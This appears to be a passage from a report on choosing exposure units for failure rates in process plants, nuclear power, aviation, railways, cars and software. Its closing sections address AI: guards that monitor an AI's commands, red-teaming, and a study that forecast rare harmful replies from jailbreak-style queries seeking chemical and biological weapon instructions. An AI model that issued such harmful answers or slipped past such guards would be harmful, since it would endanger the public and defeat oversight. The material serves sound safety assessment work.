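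Hokstad assumes that every demand also serves as a functional test. His main results are for a single channel, but they also apply to common-cause failures in a function with backup channels, since a fault that disables every channel at once has the same effect as a fault in a function with only one channel.

### Crediting demands as tests

Jin and colleagues examine when a demand can replace a test. Their example is the pipe ram of a blowout preventer, the safety equipment on an oil well. Crews close the ram routinely to hang off drill pipe, and very occasionally to stop an uncontrolled flow. The routine closures are non-critical demands. If the ram fails during one, the crew can repair it before an emergency.

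If these uses reveal every fault and crews repair it at once, then approximately

PFDavg = λ × average time between non-critical demands

For the shutdown function, more frequent routine use makes accidents rarer. Ten routine uses a year would give a PFDavg of 0.0036. With one emergency every ten years, that is 0.00036 accidents a year, compared with 0.0017 for yearly tests alone. Ten evenly spaced tests a year would lower the PFDavg to 0.0018, because random uses leave some long gaps in which a fault can stay hidden. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that the crew carry out a proper test whenever the time since the last use reaches a set limit.

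Routine use may also miss some faults. Using a ram to hang off a pipe doesn't show whether it would leak when it has to seal the well. If one fault in ten is of this kind and only the yearly test finds it, the PFDavg rises from 0.0036 to 0.0050. Routine use can also miss faults in backup channels. When at least two of three gas detectors have to agree before an alarm sounds, a successful alarm doesn't show whether the third works, so somebody has to inspect all three.

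In another example, Jin and colleagues consider three pressure transmitters, two of which have to work. The transmitters face four non-critical demands a year and are inspected after each one, but have no scheduled tests. With 5 faults per million hours in each transmitter, Jin and colleagues calculate a PFDavg of 0.00068, in the SIL 3 band. They leave out common-cause failures. If one fault in twenty disabled all three transmitters, the PFDavg would be about 0.0012, in the SIL 2 band.

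One paper proposes a medium-demand mode that would keep PFDavg as its measure. For subsea oil and gas, this mode might cover rates from one demand a year to one or two a month. The paper does not count critical demands as tests, because a failure in a real blowout can kill people. It also reports little evidence that companies systematically record how often demands occur. Without those records, nobody can check the calculation.

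### Two channels

In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, a 2015 paper from the same project as Tveit's thesis, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues studied a function with two channels, either of which can perform it alone. They found that when test intervals are long, the accident rate first rises as demands become more frequent, then falls, and then levels off or rises again. It falls because demands start to reveal a fault in one channel before the other fails. At very high demand rates, most of the remaining risk comes from failures while a channel is under repair.

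The derivation for a single channel extends to this case. If the two channels fail independently, and each demand or test reveals all existing faults and leads to immediate repair, then approximately

hazardous event rate = (2λ²/δ) × [1 − (2 − (2 + δτ)e^(−δτ))/(δτ)]

This formula approaches δ(λτ)²/3 when demands are rare and 2λ²/δ when they are frequent, which are the limits Tveit derives. The next table applies the formula to two copies of the shutdown function with yearly tests. The last column gives the accidents that common-cause failures would add if one fault in twenty disabled both copies.

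| Demands a year | Accidents a year from independent faults | Accidents a year from shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.00066 |
| 3 | 0.00036 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.00021 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0018 |

Eisinger and colleagues left out common-cause failures. Including these failures in this example would make the total accident rate keep rising as demands become more frequent, towards a ceiling of 0.0018 (one twentieth of λ), instead of falling.

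For independent faults, the standard formulas can overestimate or underestimate the accident rate. At ten demands a year, the low-demand formula gives 0.0043 accidents a year, about 20 times too many. The high-demand formula assumes that demands reveal each fault almost immediately, so that only the repair time matters. With one-week repairs, it gives 0.00005 accidents a year, but at three demands a year the hidden faults alone cause seven times that many. Eisinger and colleagues therefore warn that PFH underestimates the risk at intermediate demand rates, while Jin and colleagues call it too conservative there. For a single channel it is too conservative, because it equals λ, which is higher than the true accident rate.

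The 2015 paper recommends simulation for any function in or near this intermediate region. A direct simulation spends most of its time on demands that occur while everything is working, and it became too slow at about 100 demands per average channel lifetime. The faster version generates a demand or test only after a channel has failed. It can also handle repair times and maintenance rules that the simple formulas leave out. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) gives a closed-form expression that covers low, medium and high demand.

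How much a demand can be credited as a test depends on what operators do after it. Eisinger and colleagues require them to record the demand, test the individual components and record the results. If operators of the two-channel function only check that the shutdown worked, they will miss a single broken channel, because the other channel can complete the shutdown alone. At 100 demands a year, independent faults would then cause about 0.0013 accidents a year, 50 times as many as if operators checked both channels.

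## What nuclear power, aviation, railways and road vehicles count

Nuclear risk analysts need at least three units to describe one accident. They start from an initiating event, which is a disturbance that the safety systems have to respond to, such as the loss of outside electricity. They count these events per reactor-year, a pump's failures to start per demand, and its failures to keep running per hour. In IEC 61508 terms, an initiating event is a demand and its frequency is the demand rate.

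The pump failure figures in the first section come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma et al.), an Idaho National Laboratory report that supplies inputs for the NRC's plant risk models. It uses beta distributions for probabilities per demand and gamma distributions for rates, which can exceed 1.

Suppose a reactor needs its turbine-driven pump once in ten years (an invented figure). With the averages from Ma and colleagues, the result depends mostly on how long the pump then has to run:

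| Required running time | Chance that the pump fails | Failures when needed, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.7% | 0.0027 |
| 24 hours | 14% | 0.014 |
| 72 hours | 37% | 0.037 |

The last row assumes that the hourly failure rate stays constant for three days. Someone who sees only the figure per reactor-year can't tell which running time the analyst chose.

Some failures can't be measured per demand or per running hour. A pump taken apart for maintenance cannot start, so the Idaho report lists that unavailability separately. If maintenance takes four days a year, the pump is unavailable 1.1 per cent of the time, which is about twice its probability of failing to start. The report also gives separate probabilities for restarting a pump or reopening an injection valve during an unplanned demand.

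*Detailed Study of Emergency Diesel Generator Performance Using EPIX/RADS Database* distinguishes three failures: failing to start and reach rated speed and voltage, failing to take up the electrical load and run for an hour, and stopping after that first hour. Analysts count failures of the second kind per demand, but they count a pump's failures during its first hour of running per hour. The two conventions give the same number if each run lasts at least an hour.

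The reactor-year also has limits as a unit. A reactor that is already shut down for refuelling cannot shut down suddenly from full power, so US analysts count many initiating events per year with the chain reaction running. For floods and earthquakes, the site matters more than the reactor. In March 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Counting these as three independent failures would give a badly wrong estimate of how often a site can lose several reactors at once.

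Failure rates also change over time. Eide, Wierman and colleagues produced the original Idaho report in 2007 because studies had found that plants had improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. The 2020 update uses data from 2006 to 2020, but it covers a longer period for many initiating events because they are so rare. Analysts therefore have to choose between a small recent sample and a larger one that partly reflects older practice.

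### The billion-hour target in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts flight hours when it certifies the systems of large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The average probability of a catastrophic condition must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is.

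The target goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore set the limit for all system failures together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every possible catastrophe would have been too much work, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

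The flight hour suited their purpose, but the figure of 100 was chosen for convenience. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would use five times the budget. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft certified this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record is evidence for the whole method, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, but is only weak evidence for the number by itself.

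A rate per hour also leaves out the size of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. At the limit, one catastrophic failure condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet, and 100 such conditions would be expected to produce six occurrences in total. The FAA does not treat its limits as accident-rate goals.

### Landing risk on short and long flights

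An hourly rate works well for failures that can happen at any moment in the air, but it is poorly suited to landing failures because every flight has one landing, however long the flight is.

Consider a failure that can cause a crash only during landing, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. One aircraft type flies for an hour on average and another for ten hours:

| | One-hour flights | Ten-hour flights |
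|---|---|---|
| Probability per flight | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability divided by flight length | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Landings in 10 million flight hours | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expected crashes in 10 million flight hours | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The FAA allows a calculated result up to about three times the 10⁻⁹ limit. If engineers divide by flight length, the short-haul aircraft fails and the long-haul aircraft passes, although their landings are equally dangerous.

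The FAA therefore makes an exception for failures that matter only in certain phases of flight. Engineers calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts. This changes the unit but not the number, so both aircraft get 5 × 10⁻⁹ "per hour" and both fail the requirement.

*Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a critique on the mathematics website MathPages, calls this exception misguided. It argues that dividing by flight length treats short-haul and long-haul aircraft equally in terms of deaths per passenger-mile, and that the exception departs from European practice. The FAA's 1982 and 1988 guidance contained similar exceptions, which an expert group deliberately removed in its 2002 draft.

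The budget behind the target supports the critics. MathPages derives the limit by allowing each system failure a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. If the average flight lasts T hours, those hours contain 10⁷/T flights. With a probability P per flight, the requirement is

(10⁷/T) × P < 10⁻², which gives P/T < 10⁻⁹ per hour

This standard allows the landing of a ten-hour flight to be ten times as dangerous as that of a one-hour flight, because the longer flight has a tenth as many landings per hour. The FAA's exception applies the same limit to every landing. The two sides disagree about whether aircraft should be equally safe per hour or per landing, which calculation cannot settle.

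Landings are a better unit than flight hours for predicting accidents. If an airline moves its aircraft from ten-hour routes to two-hour routes and keeps the total hours the same, it makes five times as many landings and should expect five times as many landing crashes. A forecast based on the old hourly rate would not change.

The FAA itself mixes units in its list of accepted probabilities. It gives strong crosswinds, rejected take-offs and aborted landings per flight, and extreme gusts per flight hour. For some events it gives both values, and dividing one by the other shows the average flight length they imply:

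| Event | Per flight | Per flight hour | Implied flight length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to jettison fuel | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 hours |
| Cargo fire | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 hours |
| Lavatory fire | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 hours |
| Flight above maximum operating speed | 2 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 hours |

Rounding cannot explain an elevenfold range. The fuel figures are especially odd because they imply 36-minute flights. The values may come from different fleets, but the first three are attributed to the same Dutch study. An engineer who uses a particular aircraft's flight length to convert between the two columns could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

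The evidence behind the entries also varies. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the FAA lists 10⁻² per flight from "in-service observation" and a figure 2,500 times lower, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, from the Dutch study.

### Hidden faults on aircraft

The FAA defines "exposure time" as the period from when a part was last known to work until it is next known to work. For a hidden fault that could contribute to a serious accident, one accepted way to comply is to keep the fault rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000. A part with 4 faults per million hours that is checked every 1,000 hours has a product of 0.004, so it must be checked at least every 250 hours to meet this limit. This limit is stricter than a PFDavg limit of 1/1000 because it applies to the probability at the end of the interval, which is about twice the average.

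If a fault depends on flight cycles instead of hours, the FAA tells engineers to measure exposure in cycles. A plausible example is a landing gear part that wears each time the wheels go down. In 250 flight hours, it would go through 250 cycles on one-hour flights but 25 on ten-hour flights.

For hidden faults, it also matters whether engineers count only the flights on which a fault begins or all the flights on which it is present. MathPages gives the example of a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, 70 flights take place in that condition, compared with 70,000 if they find it after 10,000 flights. The fault rate is the same in both cases, but the danger is 1,000 times greater in the second.

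MathPages also found an error in the FAA's 2024 formula for this calculation. According to the accompanying text, engineers should add up the probabilities for all flights and divide by the number of flights. But the formula for hidden faults divides the probability at the end of one unspecified flight by the number of flights. With one fault per million flights and a check every 1,000 flights, the correct average probability is about 0.0005. If the unspecified flight is the last one before the check, the published formula gives 0.000001, which is 500 times too low.

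Averages can also hide the risk on long flights. A slow leak may be harmless on a flight of average length but empty a tank on a longer one. The FAA requires a better model than the average flight in such cases. For twin-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport, it uses the maximum flight time, including the longest diversion.

### Railways and the missing column

The European railway signalling standard EN 50129, in the edition used in 2013, had a safety integrity level (SIL) table with a single column of frequencies and none for failures on demand. Railway engineers call these frequencies tolerable hazard rates and state them per hour.

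A note in the standard, quoted by a participant in the mailing-list exchange with Creech, gives three reasons for using one column. A single column leaves less ambiguity about which SIL applies, any system that acts on demand can be modelled as a continuous one, and continuous control systems are clearly the majority in modern signalling.

Only the claim about modelling concerns how failures cause accidents, and it is true if the model includes demands. In an invented example, passengers use an emergency brake once every ten years, technicians check it once a year, and it develops 5 hidden faults per 10 million hours. Under the formula for the hazardous event rate, about 5 per cent of faults would still be present when a passenger pulls the handle, giving 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, in the SIL 3 band. An engineer who treated the brake as continuous and used the fault rate as the accident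 rate would get 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band.

Daily checks would make accidents about 350 times rarer but would not change the fault rate. To account for this benefit, the engineer has to include the demand rate and the test interval in the calculation, the same two numbers that low-demand mode requires.

In the same exchange, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld defended low-demand mode against a proposal to abolish it. He argued that rarely used functions tend not to work when needed, so they require proof tests at intervals that depend on how often demands are likely. His example outside the railways was the evacuation slide, which he said works about half the time as a rule of thumb, without giving data. Another participant noted that manufacturers also use IEC 61508 to develop single components, and that demand mode makes sense for a sensor, which only has to detect and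 report a problem.

Counting hours also leaves out traffic. Suppose a signal wrongly shows green for ten minutes. At a junction with 18 trains an hour, three trains would pass it. On a branch line with one train every two hours, the chance of any train passing it would be 1 in 12.

### Exposure classes for road vehicles

Crash statistics usually count miles driven, but carmakers also have to judge how dangerous a fault would be before anyone has driven the car. The functional safety standard ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, calls one part of that judgement "exposure". Here the word refers to how much of the time, or how often, a car is in a situation in which the fault could cause harm. Engineers can use either measure:

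| Class | Share of driving time | Frequency of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Over 10% | On almost every drive |

The same manoeuvre can have a different exposure class in each column. Reversing out of a parking space might take ten seconds of a half-hour drive, or 0.6 per cent of driving time, which makes it E2 by duration. It is E4 by frequency because it happens on almost every drive.

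Engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (strictest), based on exposure, the severity of the harm and the driver's ability to prevent it. If the fault could kill someone and the driver could hardly prevent the harm, an exposure rating of E2 leads to ASIL B and E4 to ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and 10⁻⁸ at ASIL D, so the choice of column can change the target by a factor of ten.

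How the fault causes harm determines which column fits. A fault that makes the car accelerate as soon as it occurs endangers someone behind the car only if it occurs during those ten seconds, and about one such fault in 180 will. If a fault silently disables the automatic brake for reversing, the brake will still be disabled the next time the driver reverses, so nearly every such fault can cause harm.

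Duration sometimes gives the higher class. A family that drives for 300 hours a year, including three eight-hour journeys towing a caravan, spends 8 per cent of its driving time towing. If most drivers did the same, towing would be E3 by duration but only E2 by frequency.

Engineers can also change the class by describing the situation more narrowly. Reversing in the dark in heavy rain takes up less time than reversing in general. ISO 26262 prohibits a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but deciding what is inappropriate takes judgement.

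Under the standard, engineers must also ignore the number of cars that will carry the system. At 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour and 300 hours of driving per car a year, 10,000 cars would average 0.03 such failures a year and a million cars would average three. Both fleets meet the same target, so a carmaker predicting accidents has to account for fleet size separately.

### Finding the unit from the mechanism

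In all four industries, the most accurate unit follows how the failure arises and when it can cause harm. Engineers count starts, landings or reversing manoeuvres when the danger comes with the event, and hours when it builds up with time. Many systems need both. If an aircraft has a landing risk L per flight and a risk c per hour in the air, a flight of T hours has a total risk of approximately

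P = L + cT

If each flight has a fixed risk of L = 5 × 10⁻⁹ plus a risk of c = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a one-hour flight has a total risk of 5.5 in a billion and a ten-hour flight has a total risk of 10 in a billion. The rate isn't constant in either unit, since the risk per flight nearly doubles while the risk per hour falls from 5.5 to 1 in a billion.

An analyst with records from both kinds of route could separate the two terms. The nine extra hours add 4.5 in a billion, or 0.5 in a billion per hour, and the remaining 5 in a billion come from the landing. Crashes are far too rare for this method, but it could work for common faults such as hydraulic leaks if the two fleets have similar aircraft and maintenance. Records from only one flight length would fit a pure landing risk, a pure hourly risk or any mixture of the two.

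A convenient unit can therefore work for years without anyone noticing that it is wrong. An airline that flies only two-hour routes can express its landing risk per hour, because it makes one landing for every two hours of flying. The per-hour figure becomes misleading when the length of the routes changes.

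## Software failures: a chance per input, not wear over time

A program does not decay the way a valve corrodes. Any mistake in its code has been there since release and causes a failure only when an input triggers it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) call software reliability meaningless in this sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect. Only the stream of inputs from the outside world varies.

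If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the program's failure rate is Kp per hour, so a busier program fails more often. Butler and Finelli take a program that processes ten inputs a second and whose probability of failing in ten hours must be at most 10⁻⁹. It processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so p can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At 100 inputs a second and the same p, the hourly failure rate would be ten times higher without any change to the code. Software failures also have no ceiling like the one for hardware faults, because restarting a program doesn't remove the mistake.

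### The operational profile

The value of p depends on which inputs arrive. John Musa of Bell Laboratories gave engineers a way to describe this. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies. The overall failure probability is then a weighted average:

p = sum over all input types of (share of inputs × failure probability for that type)

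Here is an invented example, in which the same cash machine software runs in two places:

| Transaction | Failure probability | Share on a high street | Share at an airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal with a domestic card | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 60% |
| Deposit | 1 in 100,000 | 19% | 10% |
| Withdrawal with a foreign card | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 30% |
| All transactions | | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

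The airport machine fails 24 times as often per transaction, although the two programs are identical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability does differ greatly between sites in practice. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Engineers can't fill such gaps by interpolation, as they often can with a physical structure. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that works with the inputs 9 and 11 may fail with 10. Musa and Ackerman point out that an input that works and one that fails can differ by a single bit out of thousands.

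### Execution time and calendar time

*A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) measures exposure in execution time, the time a processor spends running a program. Calendar time also includes hours, such as nights and weekends, when the program may not be running and so cannot fail.

Calendar time and execution time can differ greatly. In one of Musa and Ackerman's examples, testers recorded 98 failures in 73 days, but the program had executed for only 11 hours. That is an average of 1.3 failures per day, or nine per hour of execution. Neither average describes the program at the end of testing, because the testers were correcting faults as they went. In the fitted model, the rate falls from 13 failures per execution hour at the start of testing to 0.85 at the end. If nobody changes the program and its operational profile stays the same, the expected number of failures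 is proportional to execution time.

Execution time depends on the speed of the processor, as Musa and Ackerman acknowledge. Suppose a bank's program fails once in 100,000 transactions, and a new processor raises its speed from 1,000 to 2,000 transactions per hour of execution. The failure rate per execution hour doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, but customers who make the same number of transactions see the same number of failures, so transactions are the better unit here.

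Musa and Ackerman suggest a practical compromise in which suppliers can build a meter into the product to count transactions or commands, then multiply the count by the average execution time to estimate total execution time. This works as long as the average is stable. If some commands take a thousand times longer than others, someone has to decide whether a long command is one opportunity to fail or many.

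### The bound from failure-free testing

Suppose a program handles n test demands without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, and the demands are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a program handles n test inputs without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure probability per input is about 3/n. This means that a program with a failure probability above 3/n would fail at least once in at least 95 per cent of such tests. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, because −ln 0.01 is about 4.6. For a failure rate per hour, n is the number of failure-free hours.

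| Claim | Needed at 95% confidence | Needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Below 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours (125 days) | 4,600 hours (192 days) |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

Testing can demonstrate the failure probabilities in the first rows of the table. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, has a software-based protection system that was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. According to *Letter to the Editor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022), engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing. A separate hard-wired system backs it up, which is one reason the target could be so modest.

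IEC 61508's guidance on software already in use includes a table based on the same formula, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces. At 95 per cent confidence, the table requires 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 3. These are ten times the numbers needed to meet the upper limit of each band. For SIL 2, 300 demands would be enough to show a failure probability below the limit of 10⁻². The table's numbers match the one-sided bound, although Littlewood and Strigini criticise it for using two-sided confidence intervals. A two-sided interval would have an upper bound of 3.7/n.

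If one failure occurs in n demands and nobody changes the program, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Correcting the fault creates a new program, so the count of failure-free demands starts again. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount.

### Why the highest targets are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the other direction, by asking how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep working. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they derive

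P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 3,000 such hours, the chance of another 3,000 is 50 per cent. A 95 per cent chance applies only to the next 158 hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but in one of their examples, 1,000 hours of testing can support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure beforehand.

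Finding and correcting faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

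Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A test of one copy should last 1.14 million years before its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies should last 114 years. They also calculated what happens if inputs are rare in service but take only a tenth of a second each to test:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time until the first failure |
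|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testers can thus put a shutdown function that acts once a month through centuries' worth of demands in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real systems would benefit from such accelerated testing. Slow systems usually need longer for each input, and testers also have to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

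### What the test has to get right

The bound holds only if the test inputs match the operational profile. Suppose the bank tests its cash machine software with 30,000 transactions in the high-street proportions. The software has about a two in three chance of passing, and if it passes, the bank can claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. That claim is true on the high street, but at the airport the actual failure probability is three times the claimed limit. A text from the National Academies Press states the general rule that the test population has to include both common and rare or exceptional scenarios, each at its true frequency.

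Testers often break this rule on purpose. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers avoid repetitive cases to find failures sooner. In their example, this doubles the failure rate during testing, so they halve the measured rate to predict the rate in service. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how well they estimate the compression factor, which is two in this example.

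The profile can't include an input that nobody knows about. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which a ship's radar stopped working as the ship sailed through an area of the North Sea where GPS signals were jammed. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component did.

Salako and Zhao (2022) note that statistical models often treat software successes and failures as independent trials with the same probability of failure, which is mathematically convenient. Littlewood and Strigini find this plausible for a reactor protection system, where the previous demand may have been a year ago. It is much less plausible for a program that handles thousands of requests in a row and keeps data from one to the next. Inference from test results also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they miss half of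 them at random, 3,000 apparently failure-free demands support a limit no lower than 2 in 1,000.

### Failure as a state and failure as a draw

Butler and Finelli observe that a software fault can either produce one wrong output or corrupt the program's internal state and so affect later outputs. In the first case, each input is like a fresh draw from an urn. In the second, one event can spoil every later output until someone resets the program.

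Consider an invented online service with 24,000 requests a day, of which one in 10,000 fails on average. The draw and the state can produce exactly the same average:

| | Fresh draw at each request | Corrupted memory until a midnight restart |
|---|---|---|
| How failures arise | Each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing | On one day in 5,000, the memory is corrupt from a random moment onwards and every request fails |
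| Average failed requests per day | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Days with any failure | 91% | 0.02% |
| Average failed requests on such a day | 2.6 | 12,000 |
| Chance of passing a test of 30,000 requests | 5% | Over 99.9% |

The 3/n bound works in the first column. In the second, the service would almost certainly pass the test even though its failure probability is no better than the limit, because each trial is a day and the 30,000 requests cover little more than one. To show at 95 per cent confidence that memory corruption affects fewer than one day in 5,000, the company would need about 15,000 failure-free days. It could collect them faster by running many copies at once, if their memories fail independently.

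If each input is a fresh draw, the exposure unit should be the input. If failures come from a lasting state, analysts have to count whatever can start that state, such as hours of operation, sessions or restarts, then consider how long it lasts and how many inputs arrive during it. Suppose traffic grows tenfold. If corruption depends on operating time, the service will have no more bad days than before, but ten times as many requests will fail on each. If requests cause the corruption, bad days will also become more frequent.

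A fault in a software version also persists for as long as that version is in use, and it affects every copy at once. If a company issues 50 releases a year and one in 100 has a serious fault, it should expect a faulty release every two years, however many customers it has. The number of requests then determines how much damage a faulty release does before the company withdraws it.

Extending the distinction to AI agents is an inference from conventional software, not an established result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless command on one call and a destructive one on the next. Each call is a fresh draw, so calls are the natural unit. If an agent misreads its task early in a run and saves the mistake in its notes, the error is a lasting state that affects all its later actions in that run, so an analyst should count runs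 first and actions second. If training has introduced a flaw into one model version, the analyst should count versions first, and the number of calls then determines how often the flaw shows. An operator who knows only the average number of failures per call can't tell these cases apart.

### Whether software has a failure probability at all

Some engineers reject the idea that software has a probability of failure. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list exchange, Tudor (2015) argued that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur, so it either works in its context of use or it doesn't, and that an unpredictable world does not make the program itself random. Littlewood (2015) replied that reliability could be described as a property of a "(software, environment) pair". Tudor had already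 agreed that the environment was almost certainly random, so much of their disagreement was about whether to assign the probability to the program alone or to the program and its environment together.

The disagreement is larger in practice. The aviation software standard DO-178C does not let engineers use software failure rates in a safety assessment the way they use hardware rates, while IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing. Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C. They give the example of a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use, when its 16-bit counter wraps around to zero. Just before that use, the 3/n formula would put the probability of failure below 1 in 21,000.

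Ladkin replies that these are not valid trials, because each one depends on the ones before it. Testers have to define where a trial starts and ends and reset the memory before each one. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result then applies only to a program that operators also reset in service. If they leave it on for months, tests that begin from a clean memory will never reveal the counter problem.

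Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook sampling mistake, since the test should have covered all the dates on which the program would be used. They are right about the sampling, because a tester who chose 3,000 dates at random from a four-year cycle would have had an 87 per cent chance of including the leap day. But an operator could not tell from the correct average, one bad day in 1,461, that every copy in the world will fail on the same day.

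Daniels and Tudor also deny that testing a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to testing one copy for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two tests the same or very nearly the same if each copy performs one trial and the single copy performs a million. He is right if each trial is a fresh draw, but Daniels and Tudor are right about a fault that builds up in memory over 100 hours, because none of the million copies would run long enough to fail.

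Daniels and Tudor recommend better requirements, mathematical proof of programs and the development process in DO-178C as an alternative to statistics. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to that standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument. The record describes aircraft after years of flying, but a regulator needs evidence about a new system before it enters service. The record also excludes failures caused by mistakes in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its specification required after a sensor failed, but the specification was unsafe.

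Engineers usually verify critical software by understanding how it works, but in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this seldom feasible for behaviour produced by machine learning. Developers must instead rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence. Red-teaming inputs also do not follow the operational profile, so the rate at which they cause failures is not an estimate of p in ordinary use.

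They recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the AI's behaviour during operation and is easier for engineers to verify thoroughly. A guard can also make statistical testing more practical. Testing a complete system to a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million failure-free demands. With a guard, testing the AI on 30,000 demands might show that it issues a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 demands, and testing the guard on 3,000 dangerous commands might show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Together, these results would support the same 10⁻⁷ at about 90 per cent confidence. The 3,000 commands must resemble those the AI would really issue, and examples are hard to collect if the AI rarely issues dangerous commands.

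## Experiments that measure AI failures per query, per run and per hour

Queries to a language model differ enormously in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these differences and used them to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

A query's elicitation probability, as Jones and colleagues define it, is the probability that a model's reply to that query shows a given behaviour. A query that a model refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. One reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so to estimate a probability, researchers can either sample many replies to the query or pick one harmful sentence and calculate how likely the model is to write it. Jones and colleagues mostly used the second method because it takes much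 less computation.

### Forecasting the worst query in 90,000

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries that tried to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

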